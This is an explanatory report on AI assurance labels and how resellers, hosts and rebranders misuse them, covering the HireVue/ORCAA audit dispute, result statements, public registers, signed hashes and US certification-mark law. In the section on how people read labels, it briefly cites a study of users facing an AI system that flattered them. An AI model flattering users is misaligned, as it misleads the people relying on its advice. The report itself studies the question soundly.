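# Protecting AI assurance labels from misuse by resellers and rebranders

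## What an AI assurance label says, and how resale changes it

An AI assurance label is a mark, badge, certificate or standard phrase indicating to buyers that an AI system or its maker passed an evaluation or audit. Such labels exist because most buyers cannot test an AI system themselves and have little reason to trust the seller's claims. They resemble the energy ratings on refrigerators and the organic seals on food. Unlike a refrigerator, however, an AI system often passes through several companies that can each alter it before anyone uses it. A label that was accurate when issued can therefore be wrong by the time the system is used, even if nobody forged anything.

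### Evaluation, audit, certification

An evaluation is one or more tests of an AI system. For example, an evaluator might measure how often a customer-service system reveals another customer's address when a user tries to trick it. An audit is broader. The auditor checks a company's claims, or the requirements of a standard, against evidence, which can include evaluation results, internal records and staff interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of the most advanced developers as rigorous third-party verification of their safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information.

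Certification is a decision based on an independent evaluation. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), borrows a definition in which an independent body states that a system "has successfully met some pre-established criteria". The assurance label is the public sign of that decision, and often the only part of the process a buyer sees.

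People use these words loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups them all under "third-party assessment". Grouping them this way is reasonable in a survey of legislation but risky in an advertisement, because a company can truthfully say that outsiders evaluated its system even if the system did poorly.

The evaluated system is the exact model version, settings, instructions, tools and safeguards to which a result applies. The scope of the result covers that system, its uses, the properties tested and the period of validity. Two bodies can share responsibility for a label. The scheme owner sets the standard, owns the label and decides who may use it, while the certification body checks applicants and issues certificates.

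### What the labels of 2026 cover

A label can describe a model, a finished product or a company's management system. The model is the trained network alone. A finished product adds instructions, connected tools, filters and an interface to the model. A management system is the set of policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI work, and a company with a good one can still make a bad product.

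The safety-testing company UL offers a Verified Mark for AI Model Transparency. UL scores transparency on a 100-point scale, based mainly on how the developer discloses and describes the dataset, the system's architecture and user consent. A score above 50 can earn a rating from Silver to Diamond. The mark mostly concerns documentation, so a buyer would be wrong to read "Diamond" as a grade for safe behaviour.

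AIUC-1 is a product label for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) of Schellman, a firm that performs these audits, explains that the assessment covers specific agent deployments, which are chosen at the start. AIUC tests the chosen agent for failures such as invented answers, leaked data and prompt injection (hostile instructions in text the agent reads). An outside auditor reviews the evidence and, according to the audit firm Sensiba, sends a report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The certificate attests that a particular agent, as its vendor deployed it, met the standard.

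IEEE CertifAIEd is also a product label, but it concerns ethics. The engineers' association IEEE first agrees the scope with the applicant. Its authorised experts then identify the system's ethical risks, choose the criteria that fit those risks and assess the system. IEEE uses the mark to attest that this one system conforms to those criteria.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation's AI management system meets an international standard. It does not cover how any particular agent behaves, so a company can hold one while selling an agent that no outsider has tested. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) reports that a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, has no equivalent outside check. The security specialist Zeltser points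 out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC accredits its own auditors.

Singapore's AI Verify is closer to a toolkit than a label. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) allows companies to assess themselves and sets no pass or fail. For generative AI, the Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* now includes software that companies use to document their own practices and generate a summary report. A company can truthfully say "We used AI Verify," but the buyer still won't know how the system performed or who assessed it.

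Publicity can blur what a label covers even before a product is resold. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, lets organisations add the AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries in its public STAR Registry, which also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In the announcement, its chief executive referred to "AIUC-1 certified organizations", although the tests concern agents. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, an accounting-software company, called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certification, but a platform may contain many agents. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", according to Zeltser, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to put forward. He advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

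That advice is harder to follow when the badge appears without the report. A certified company receives both, and the glossary entry *AIUC-1 Certification* from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, lists a website footer and sales material among the places where the badge may appear.

### Why audits are multiplying

Sellers will soon have more audit results to quote. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that committed them to outside assessment of their safety controls but set no dates. In December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as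 Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

State legislatures are pushing the same way. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes laws that three states enacted in 2026:

- Illinois requires developers of frontier models to undergo an annual independent audit and sets rules for publishing the results.
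- California is creating a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone outside it to offer or conduct an AI audit.
- Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors.

Accountants have also entered the market. In October, the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification that they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

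This matters for resale because other companies build products on the models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An audit of a developer's safety controls assesses only the developer, but every company further down the supply chain can truthfully write "built on independently audited AI". That claim also creates an implied endorsement, which is an unstated suggestion that an evaluator or authority approves of a product or seller.

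The accord leaves plenty of room for this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. She warns that, where major risks fall outside a narrow scope, "customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system". Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter entry rules, but her point about scope still holds. By her account, the accord has outsiders assess whether a company's controls work, while the December statement has an auditor "monitor model safety". These are different jobs that produce different results to quote.

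There are also too few people with the skills to staff a strong oversight regime, as Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. When audits are due by a fixed date and there aren't enough skilled people to do them, superficial checks become tempting.

### From developer to buyer

In a long sales chain, access to an AI system passes from the developer through a hosting company, an integrator and a white-label vendor to the buyer. Chains are often shorter, and one company may do several of these jobs. A reseller is any company in the chain that sells access to another company's AI system, under its own name or the other company's.

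The developer trains the model and sets its default safeguards. If the developer releases a revised version under the same name, a certificate for "the model" no longer identifies a specific version.

The hosting company runs the model on its own machines and charges for access. To save money, it can store the model's numbers at lower precision, which may change some answers. It can also reduce how much text the model takes in, change the settings that control how varied the answers are, or leave out a filter that the developer ran alongside the model. It can also answer with a different model from the one it bills for, and researchers have measured this practice among resellers.

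The integrator turns access to a model into a working product. It writes the standing instructions and connects databases and tools, and it may train the model further on its own examples. These choices determine much of what the product does. For example, a model that can only write text has few ways to cause harm directly, but it gains many more if the integrator lets it issue refunds or delete records.

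A white-label vendor sells another company's AI system under its own brand, which makes it the brand owner, the company under whose name the product reaches the buyer. Even if it leaves the software untouched, it may change the stated purpose, the customers and the advertising claims, and some of these changes can give it legal duties of its own. The buyer can also alter the result, for instance by switching off human review or by using the product on people no evaluator had in mind.

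Results go out of date even without resale, because AI systems change as developers adjust models and the software around them and as users change their behaviour. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may mislead "in some respects within days or weeks". Their warning concerns a developer under audit, which at least knows what it changed, whereas a vendor three sales away may not know that anything changed. NTIA cites a related concern from the Center for Democracy and Technology that assessments before deployment may not fully capture how a system behaves in a particular context of use.

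This invented example, which later sections return to, shows how a label passes from a developer to a reseller's product. A developer releases Model M. An evaluator tests it for customer service, with fixed instructions, a tool that looks up deliveries and a separate filter that removes personal data from replies. The tests cover leaks of personal data and resistance to prompt injection. The system passes, and the developer receives a certificate valid for twelve months. A hosting company then serves Model M without the filter. A white-label vendor buys access, instructs the model to rank job applicants and connects it to a store of CVs. The vendor sells the product as a recruitment assistant that is "independently certified safe".

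No one has tested whether the assistant ranks applicants fairly, which is the first thing an employer would want to know. The word "certified" refers to a real certificate, but "safe" has replaced two named properties, and the phrase omits the customer-service use. The vendor may have copied the phrase, without intending to deceive anyone, from a host's sales page that had already shortened the finding.

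### How labels fail

The recruitment assistant's slogan contains two failures, a stretched scope and a transferred result. A scheme owner has to guard against seven failures in total, and each can happen to Model M.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Stretching the scope | The developer advertises Model M as "certified for business use", though the evaluator tested only customer service. |
| Transferring a result to another product | The vendor shows Model M's certificate on the sales page of its recruitment assistant. |
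| Substituting the model | The hosting company bills for Model M and answers some requests with a cheaper model. |
| Using a lapsed result | The developer keeps the badge in its website footer after the twelve months run out. |
| Presenting participation or registration as approval | The vendor completes a self-assessment, pays for a registry listing and calls its assistant "approved". |
| Counterfeiting the mark | A seller with no certificate copies the badge from the developer's website. |
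| Issuing a label without real checks | A certification body certifies the recruitment assistant after reading only the vendor's description of it. |

Counterfeiting is the easiest of these to recognise, and a scheme owner that has registered its label as a certification mark has a legal claim against the copier. Much of the difficulty comes from sellers who make only true statements.

IEEE's own programme shows how similar registration and approval can look. Alongside full certification, IEEE licenses individual assessors to carry out a basic review and use an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. The company whose product they review pays $499 a year for a registry listing, and an upgrade to full certification costs $2,999. IEEE states openly that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification, but it also advertises that they prove a company's "dedication to ethical AI".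 The two labels share a brand name, so a buyer has to know that "assessed with" refers to the lesser one.

OWASP, a non-profit, publishes a security standard for language models. In *Assessment and Certification*, it says that it certifies no vendors or software, and it advises caution about any trust mark that claims certification to the standard. It still lets other firms sell assessments against the standard, provided they do not claim official OWASP certification. A buyer may therefore see OWASP's name on a badge that OWASP has never vetted.

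Weak checking is harder to see from outside, so critics look at incentives. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible, while the vendor chooses its own auditor. Zeltser compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid the agencies. AIUC's founders reply that failures of certified agents would cost their insurance business money. This gives AIUC a real incentive to test properly, but only for the agents it insures.

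A lapsed result can be hard to spot too, because a certificate can stop being reliable before its printed expiry date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions explicitly and automatically become invalid once a key assumption fails. Under that rule, Model M's certificate stopped covering the hosted version on the day the hosting company left out the filter, even though most of the certificate's twelve months remained.

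## Writing and publishing a result so that its limits stay attached

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse when one of its assumptions fails. This can work only if buyers can find out what the assumptions were. The natural place to list them is a result statement, a short public document in which the evaluator says what it tested, what it found and what it left out. Badges and slogans should abbreviate that document and include a reference to it.

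### What a result statement contains

| Field | Content | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| System identity | Developer, product name, exact version | Transferring a result; substituting the model |
| Configuration | Instructions, tools, filters, settings, numerical precision | Transferring a result to an altered system |
| Standard | Name and edition, with the pass criteria | Presenting participation as approval |
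| Properties tested | Each property, the method and the measured result | Stretching the scope; issuing a label without real checks |
| Exclusions | Uses and properties outside the tests | Stretching the scope |
| Evaluator | Who tested, who paid, what access they had | Issuing a label without real checks |
| Dates | Testing, issue, expiry, and changes that end validity early | Using a lapsed result |
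| Permitted short wording | The only sentence sellers may use in advertising | Stretching the scope |
| Register number | A unique code that leads to the public entry | Counterfeiting; using a lapsed result |

These fields let a buyer, competitor or journalist catch a seller's lie by comparing two pieces of text, but they don't stop a seller who is willing to lie.

Certificates for management systems already have many of these fields. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires a certificate to include the client's name, the relevant dates, a unique code, the edition of the standard and an unambiguous scope. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the clauses. A certificate for an AI product should also state the product's configuration,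 because companies further down the sales chain can change it.

Exclusions are the hardest field to write because every evaluation leaves out too many things to list. A workable rule is to include the untested properties that a buyer would probably assume were tested. For a customer-service model, these might include the accuracy of its answers and its performance in other languages.

Most people will read only the short wording of a result, so the evaluator should write it, and sellers should use it whole or not at all. Terms published by IECEx, a product certification scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, already require clients who pass on certification documents to reproduce them in full or as the scheme specifies. The licence for a mark can apply the same rule to advertising.

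### HireVue and ORCAA

A dispute over a hiring product in January 2021 showed what can happen when the seller writes the short summary of a result. HireVue sells software that records job interviews and scores the candidates. In 2019 a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the company's AI assessments were unfair and deceptive. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), whose founder, Cathy O'Neil, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book critical of how algorithms are used.

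ORCAA did the work in April and May 2020. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), it examined fairness and bias in one use case, the pre-built assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded answers and games in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability. Candidates were then ranked by score. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

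The auditors interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They sorted the concerns by importance, reviewed internal documents and recorded the fixes HireVue planned. Their first finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

In the report, ORCAA also wrote that this was not a comprehensive audit and did not cover custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case, and it warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. It accepted HireVue's word on which fixes were complete.

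HireVue (2021) announced the audit in a press release on 12 January. ORCAA had written "The assessments", meaning the ones it examined. HireVue replaced "The" with its own name in brackets, so the finding appeared to cover its assessments in general. The next sentence did mention early-career candidates, but called them "a representative use case". Lindsey Zuloaga (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, quoted the finding at greater length in a blog post in *Industry leadership* the same day, and also called the assessment representative.

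At least one reporter repeated the broad version of the result. In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, Kahn (2021) reported in Fortune that an audit of HireVue's algorithms had given the company mostly good marks. He described several of the recommendations but did not mention that the audit covered a single use case.

Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" to suggest that the audit had found no bias in its many assessments. He argued that ORCAA had not examined the products that drew the criticism. He could not quote the report as proof because HireVue let him download it only after he agreed not to share it. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* added that the report contained no analysis of code or training data. Liz O'Sullivan,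 who co-founded an AI monitoring company, praised ORCAA's analysis but said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* that using it as marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the results. HireVue also pointed out to The Markup that it had published the report and that the release named the scenario. Zuloaga said ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case and that the one chosen overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take.

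That reply is partly right. ORCAA did want a concrete case, and much of the underlying software may well have been common to other assessments. But in the audited use, candidates could be rejected based on their scores, and Parker told Kahn that only about 20% of customers used the predictive feature. That figure supports ORCAA's warning about representativeness more than it supports HireVue's description.

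O'Neil was best placed to correct the claim, but she would not comment on the audit. Her colleague Jacob Appel told VentureBeat that any problems with how HireVue released the results were connected to the lack of legal standards. Still, ORCAA could have made the misreading harder. The sentence stating its main finding did not name the audited product, and the limits were two pages earlier, so anyone quoting only that sentence would leave them out.

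An accurate version of HireVue's claim needs only a few more words:

> In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career candidates. It found that these assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. ORCAA did not audit our custom assessments, and the case it studied may not represent our business overall. It relied on our account of which fixes were complete.

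For a headline, "ORCAA audits fairness of HireVue's early-career assessments" would do. It is still good publicity.

### Why a management-system certificate is not a product mark

HireVue stretched a finding about one product to cover others. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover any product, because the standard sets requirements for an AI management system "within the context of an organization" (ISO, 2023, clause 1). A company can assess an agent's risks, write them down, decide to accept them and still conform.

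Clause 8.3.1 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, as NABCB reproduces it, prohibits a client from putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or using it "in any other way that may be interpreted as denoting product conformity". Certification bodies must also contractually require clients not to imply that the certificate covers a product or service. ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for AI, requires the certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 17030, the standard for third-party marks (ISO, 2021), allows a mark on a product only if it comes from a product scheme.

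Companies may still mention the certificate in words. European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) prohibits the mark on milk bottles but allows a statement if it refers to the management system. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the statement must name the client, the type of management system, the standard and the certification body. An AI company could write "Example Ltd's AI management system holds ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certification from Body X".

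Software often has no physical packaging, so the rule needs some interpretation. Bureau Veritas, a certification body, lets clients show a management-system mark on a web page that displays a product, though it may require an explanatory statement. That seems risky for AI, because a product page is often the only packaging that the buyer of an online service sees, and a badge beside the "Buy" button looks like a certification of the product. The company's general information page is a safer place for the mark.

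Certifiers differ in how carefully they handle the short wording. NQA, another certification body, accepts "ISO 9001:2015 Certified by NQA" but rejects "We are ISO certified", which omits the standard, its edition and the certifier. In *You have completed ISO/IEC 42001 certification*, the audit firm A-LIGN gives clients a ready-made social media post that presents the certificate as validating a commitment to data security, which is a different and narrower subject than AI management. A-LIGN also recommends sharing the certificate only under a non-disclosure agreement. Buyers can still ask the certification body, which must normally confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks.

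### Badges, grades and scores

A result can reach the buyer as a pass/fail badge, a grade or a number. HireVue's own fairness test, which ORCAA describes, shows what each format leaves out. HireVue divides the pass rate of the lowest-scoring group by that of the highest-scoring group. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93. With a large enough sample, HireVue treats a ratio above 0.8 as no evidence of a practically significant disadvantage.

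With a pass threshold of 0.8, a badge would look the same for a score of 0.81 as for 0.99. A published score shows the difference, but few buyers know the threshold. Grades could sort the results into bands that are easy to compare, though someone has to choose where the bands begin.

Grades do more damage when they combine unlike properties. A system that scores 95 for documentation and 40 for resisting prompt injection averages 67.5, which might earn a silver grade, but a company about to let the system issue refunds needs to see the prompt injection score. UL's transparency ratings avoid some of this problem by grading a single subject.

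Scores can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Suppose an evaluator makes *n* independent attempts to extract personal data and none succeeds. The true leak rate *p* may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 attempts with no leaks, the evaluator can therefore report with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 0.1%, but only for attacks like the ones it tried.

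Some designers of AI labels list facts instead of giving a verdict. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes labels modelled on nutrition labels, with entries for the type of model, data retention and human oversight. This format suits disclosure, but it leaves the judgement to buyers who may have wanted a label because they could not assess the product themselves.

For most schemes, the best combination is a badge that names each property the system passed a test for, with a statement that gives the measured figures. A grade makes sense where many products take the same test.

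### How people read AI labels

Research gives scheme owners good reason to worry about the badge. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. They concluded that labels can effectively communicate that an AI system is trustworthy and can ease worries about privacy.

Later work has found stronger reactions. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments and found that a simple label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. The first experiment compared a label with no label among 128 volunteers recruited through social media and direct messages. They were mostly residents of Germany and averaged 28 years old, so they don't represent corporate buyers well. Labels that listed principles of trustworthy AI had a larger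 effect than plain ones, so adding text to a label may reassure readers rather than make them more careful.

De Almeida and colleagues also found that seeing a labelled system lowered trust in unlabelled ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people judged news posts partly by whether they carried a label for AI-generated images, and that labelling made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled AI images. A missing label can therefore count for or against a product, depending on what readers think the label means. When it counts against the product, white-label vendors have a commercial reason to borrow a label.

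Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants wanted verification most, but verification seals were the ones they understood least. Trust may have generally stayed the same because labels mainly help systems that already seem moderately trustworthy, an explanation that *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reviews. If trust depends on the issuer, the evaluator's name is the most valuable part of the badge and the part a reseller has most reason to copy.

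In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" car AI. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. No software test measures benevolence, so permitted wording should avoid "trustworthy". "Passed" followed by the name of a property is plainer and safer.

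A blunt warning may not solve the problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three warnings on 2,610 people using an AI system that flattered its users. A basic notice that they were dealing with AI made no measurable difference. Warnings about flattery lowered trust slightly, with moral trust falling by 0.18 standard deviations in one condition. The warnings had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

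These experiments mostly measured trust and willingness to use a system, but a scheme owner needs to know whether readers understand the scope of the result. It can test this cheaply by showing likely buyers the badge and short wording, then asking whether the result covers use in recruitment, another brand or a newer version. If many answer wrongly, it can rewrite the wording.

### The public register

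Readers who want the details need a public register, which is the scheme owner's open list of certificates with their scope and current status. ISO/IEC 17030 requires whoever issues a mark to keep an up-to-date list of what has received it. Publishing that list means buyers don't have to ask for it.

Published results are hard to count when they are scattered, as with bias audits of hiring software in New York City. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit that companies had made public under the city's Local Law 144. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They had to qualify the total with "to our knowledge". An outsider who finds no audit for a company cannot easily tell whether the company skipped the audit, did not need one or published it somewhere obscure.

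Each register entry needs a permanent number and one of four states:

- **Valid:** the certificate is in force for the stated scope.
- **Suspended:** the scheme owner has paused the certificate, for example during an investigation, and the holder may not use the label until the owner restores it.
- **Withdrawn:** the scheme owner has ended the certificate early, and the holder must remove every reference to it from advertising.
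- **Expired:** the period of validity ran out without renewal. This implies no fault in the product.

Scheme owners should keep withdrawn and expired entries online, with the date of each change. If they delete an entry, a buyer holding an old brochure cannot tell a withdrawn certificate from a typing error. The dates also show whether the certificate was valid on the day of purchase.

The badge should link to its entry in the register. On a website, the register's server can supply the image, so that the badge changes when the status does. A badge in a brochure or screenshot cannot update, so it needs a printed number and expiry date. BSI's *Management System Standard Certification* requires clients to place the certificate number below the mark for this purpose.

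A vendor can copy Model M's badge along with its link to the register, and the link will still lead to a genuine entry marked "Valid". The entry therefore has to name the products, sellers and web addresses that may carry the badge. Buyers should also reach the register through an address they already know, because a forger can build a fake register as easily as a fake badge.

Certificates may carry a second logo showing that an accreditation body has checked the certifier. These logos are changing in 2026. Global ACI, the new international accreditation body, accepts the older IAF and ILAC marks as equivalent to its own for a limited time (*Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, 2026). An unfamiliar or old logo is therefore not by itself a sign of forgery.

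### Tying the result to the exact system

A register entry identifies a system by name and version, and a developer can reuse both. A signed record is more exact, because it ties the result to the system's files. It works like this:

1. The developer freezes the evaluated system. This means the files of weights (the model's learned numbers) and a configuration file listing the instructions, tools, filter version, precision and settings.
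2. The evaluator runs a hash function such as SHA-256 on each file. The function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, the digest. Identical files always give the same digest, a change to a single bit almost certainly gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches.
3. The evaluator lists the file names and digests in a fixed order, then hashes the list. The resulting digest, *D*, stands for the whole system.
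4. The evaluator puts *D* into the result statement and signs the statement with a private key that only it holds.
5. The scheme owner publishes the signed statement in the register with a time stamp. An append-only log, which permits additions but no silent edits, makes backdating detectable.
6. Anyone can use the evaluator's public key to check that nobody has altered the statement. Anyone who also has the files can repeat steps 2 and 3 and compare the answer with *D*.

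The second step is the weakest. An evaluator that hashes the files it ran can vouch that the results came from those files. If the developer supplies the digest and lets the evaluator test only over the internet, the evaluator is signing on the developer's word that the digest matches the system it tested. The statement should make clear which of these happened. Some components may have no files to hash, such as a filter that another company runs as a service. For those, the record can include only a name, version and date.

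Developers may not want to reveal their instructions, and a digest lets them commit to the text without publishing it. But a rival could discover short instructions by hashing likely guesses until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it and disclosing that value only to auditors.

A digest mismatch proves only that the files differ. Storing the weights at lower precision changes the digest and may change the model's behaviour, but a harmless change of file format also changes the digest. Someone then has to do a change assessment to check whether the differences could alter the result.

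The larger limitation is that a buyer with only an API (a connection through which its software sends requests and receives answers) never receives the weights, so it cannot hash them. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they restrict outsiders' access to their systems.

The hosting company can show the buyer *D*, the result statement and a valid signature no matter which model it runs, because all three are public. Sending *D* with every answer would not help, since a program can attach the same number to a cheaper model's output. The buyer can verify that the evaluator tested Model M, but not that Model M produced the answer.

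A host could also sign a promise that it serves the system with digest *D*. This doesn't prove that it does, but the signed promise is useful evidence if it later turns out to be false. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded, can provide stronger evidence of what the host is running, but no signature can show that the evaluator chose good tests.

### Model M's statement and register entry

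For Model M, the result statement might read as follows. The names and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model M, version 2.1, from Example Developer |
| Configuration | Customer-service instructions, version 4; delivery look-up tool; personal-data filter F3; 16-bit weights |
| Standard | Example Scheme for Customer-Service AI, 2026 edition |
| Personal-data leaks | Pass: 0 in 3,000 attempts (95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%; limit 0.5%) |
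| Prompt injection | Pass: 12 successful attacks in 1,500 (0.8%; limit 2%) |
| Exclusions | Ranking or judging people, including recruitment; fairness between groups; accuracy of answers; languages other than English; other tools |
| Evaluator | Example Evaluator, paid by the developer; ran and hashed the files itself |
| Dates | Tested 8–19 June 2026; issued 1 July 2026; expires 30 June 2027 |
| Ends early if | Anyone changes the model version, instructions, tools or precision, or removes or replaces filter F3 |
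| Permitted short wording | "Model M 2.1 with filter F3 passed Example Scheme's tests for personal-data leaks and prompt injection in customer service. Valid to 30 June 2027. Register no. EX-0417." |

The register entry repeats the scope and adds what a buyer needs to check a badge:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | EX-0417 |
| Status | Valid |
| History | Issued 1 July 2026; no suspensions or changes of scope |
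| Certificate holder | Example Developer |
| Products that may carry the badge | Model M 2.1 in the configuration above |
| Sellers and web addresses | Example Developer's own site only |
| Signed record | Digest *D*, the evaluator's signature and public key, and a time stamp |

An employer considering the "independently certified safe" recruitment assistant could ask the vendor for the register number. The entry would show that the certificate is valid but belongs to a different company, covers a customer-service system with a filter, and excludes recruitment. The employer could reject the claim on that basis, even though it still couldn't tell whether the assistant runs on Model M.

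## Owning the mark and licensing its use

An employer who looks up EX-0417 can reject the recruitment assistant's claim but cannot make the vendor take it down. The scheme owner can do so if it legally owns the badge and has licensed it on clear terms. In the United States, it would normally register the badge as a certification mark, which others use with the owner's permission to show that their goods or services meet the owner's standard. An owner that neglects the duties that come with registration can lose the mark.

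### How a certification mark differs from a trademark

A certification mark indicates that a product meets a standard, whoever made it, whereas a trademark identifies who made or sold the product. A trademark owner can generally refuse to let others use its mark, but the owner of a certification mark must accept every applicant that meets the standard. Fromer compares this duty to compulsory licensing in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (2017). In most other respects, courts protect the two kinds of mark alike. An owner can have rights in a mark without registering it, but registration brings better remedies in federal court.

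An applicant must give the US Patent and Trademark Office a copy of its standard. The registration also contains a certification statement, which defines what the mark certifies. *Missing the (Certification) Mark* (Rubin, 2019) shows that these statements vary widely. The statement for "Made in Tennessee" refers to the certifier's own standards, while the one for "Made in Alaska" has four parts and includes rules on documenting raw materials from other states. An owner can later amend its statement but may not "alter materially" what the statement covers.

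That limit matters for AI because a scheme has to revise its tests often. The safer course is to put the certified properties in the statement and leave attack methods and thresholds to a dated edition of the standard. Model M's scheme might use this:

> The mark certifies that a customer-service AI system, in the configuration recorded in the owner's register, has passed the owner's tests for personal data leaks and prompt injection.

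### The four grounds for cancellation

Anyone who believes that a registered certification mark damages them can petition to cancel it at any time, and the Federal Trade Commission can do so without paying the fee. Paragraph 5 of the U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration* section (15 U.S.C. 1064) lists four grounds that apply only to certification marks. These grounds often come up when an owner tries to enforce its rights. In *Running Like Clockwork*, the trademark lawyer Heavner (2013) says that a company accused of infringement can raise any of them in its defence. A scheme owner that sues the recruitment vendor should therefore expect the vendor to challenge the mark.

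The first ground is that the owner does not control the use of the mark, or cannot legitimately do so. An AI evaluator runs this risk if it emails a badge file to every company that passes and never checks how they use it. Fromer gives the example of a "Made in USA" certifier that handed out its mark without overseeing where businesses made their goods. An AI badge that a vendor earns by filling in a form could be challenged on the same ground.

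The second ground is that the owner produces or markets the goods or services that carry the mark. A company that develops models cannot put its own certification mark on them. Safety tools are a harder case. If the owner of Model M's scheme also sold filter F3, which is part of the certified configuration, a challenger could argue that the owner was marketing part of the certified product and had a reason to fail systems with rival filters. Selling a tool that never carries the mark, such as software for running tests, is much less risky. The owner may advertise the scheme and the products that pass, as long as it sells none of those products. AIUC insures agents that it certifies, but whatever its incentives, this ground probably does not apply to it, because insurance is not an AI agent.

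The third ground is that the owner allows the mark to be used for purposes other than certification. A start-up that uses one logo for both its consulting business and its badge is at risk on this ground, and it should design a second logo. It should also refuse the badge to sponsors, members and companies that have only completed a self-assessment.

A licensee's brand name can also cause trouble if it includes the certification mark. In a 2012 case that Heavner analyses, the watch company Swiss Watch International tried to cancel the marks "Swiss" and "Swiss Made" because their owner, the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry, let companies use trademarks such as "Swiss Army". The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which hears cancellation petitions, held that the rule prohibits only trademarks identical or virtually identical to the certification mark. But it warned that if such a licensee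 fell below the standard, the owner might have to force it to give up its brand. If an AI vendor named its product "EX-Certified Assist", the label's owner would face this problem when the vendor's certificate lapsed.

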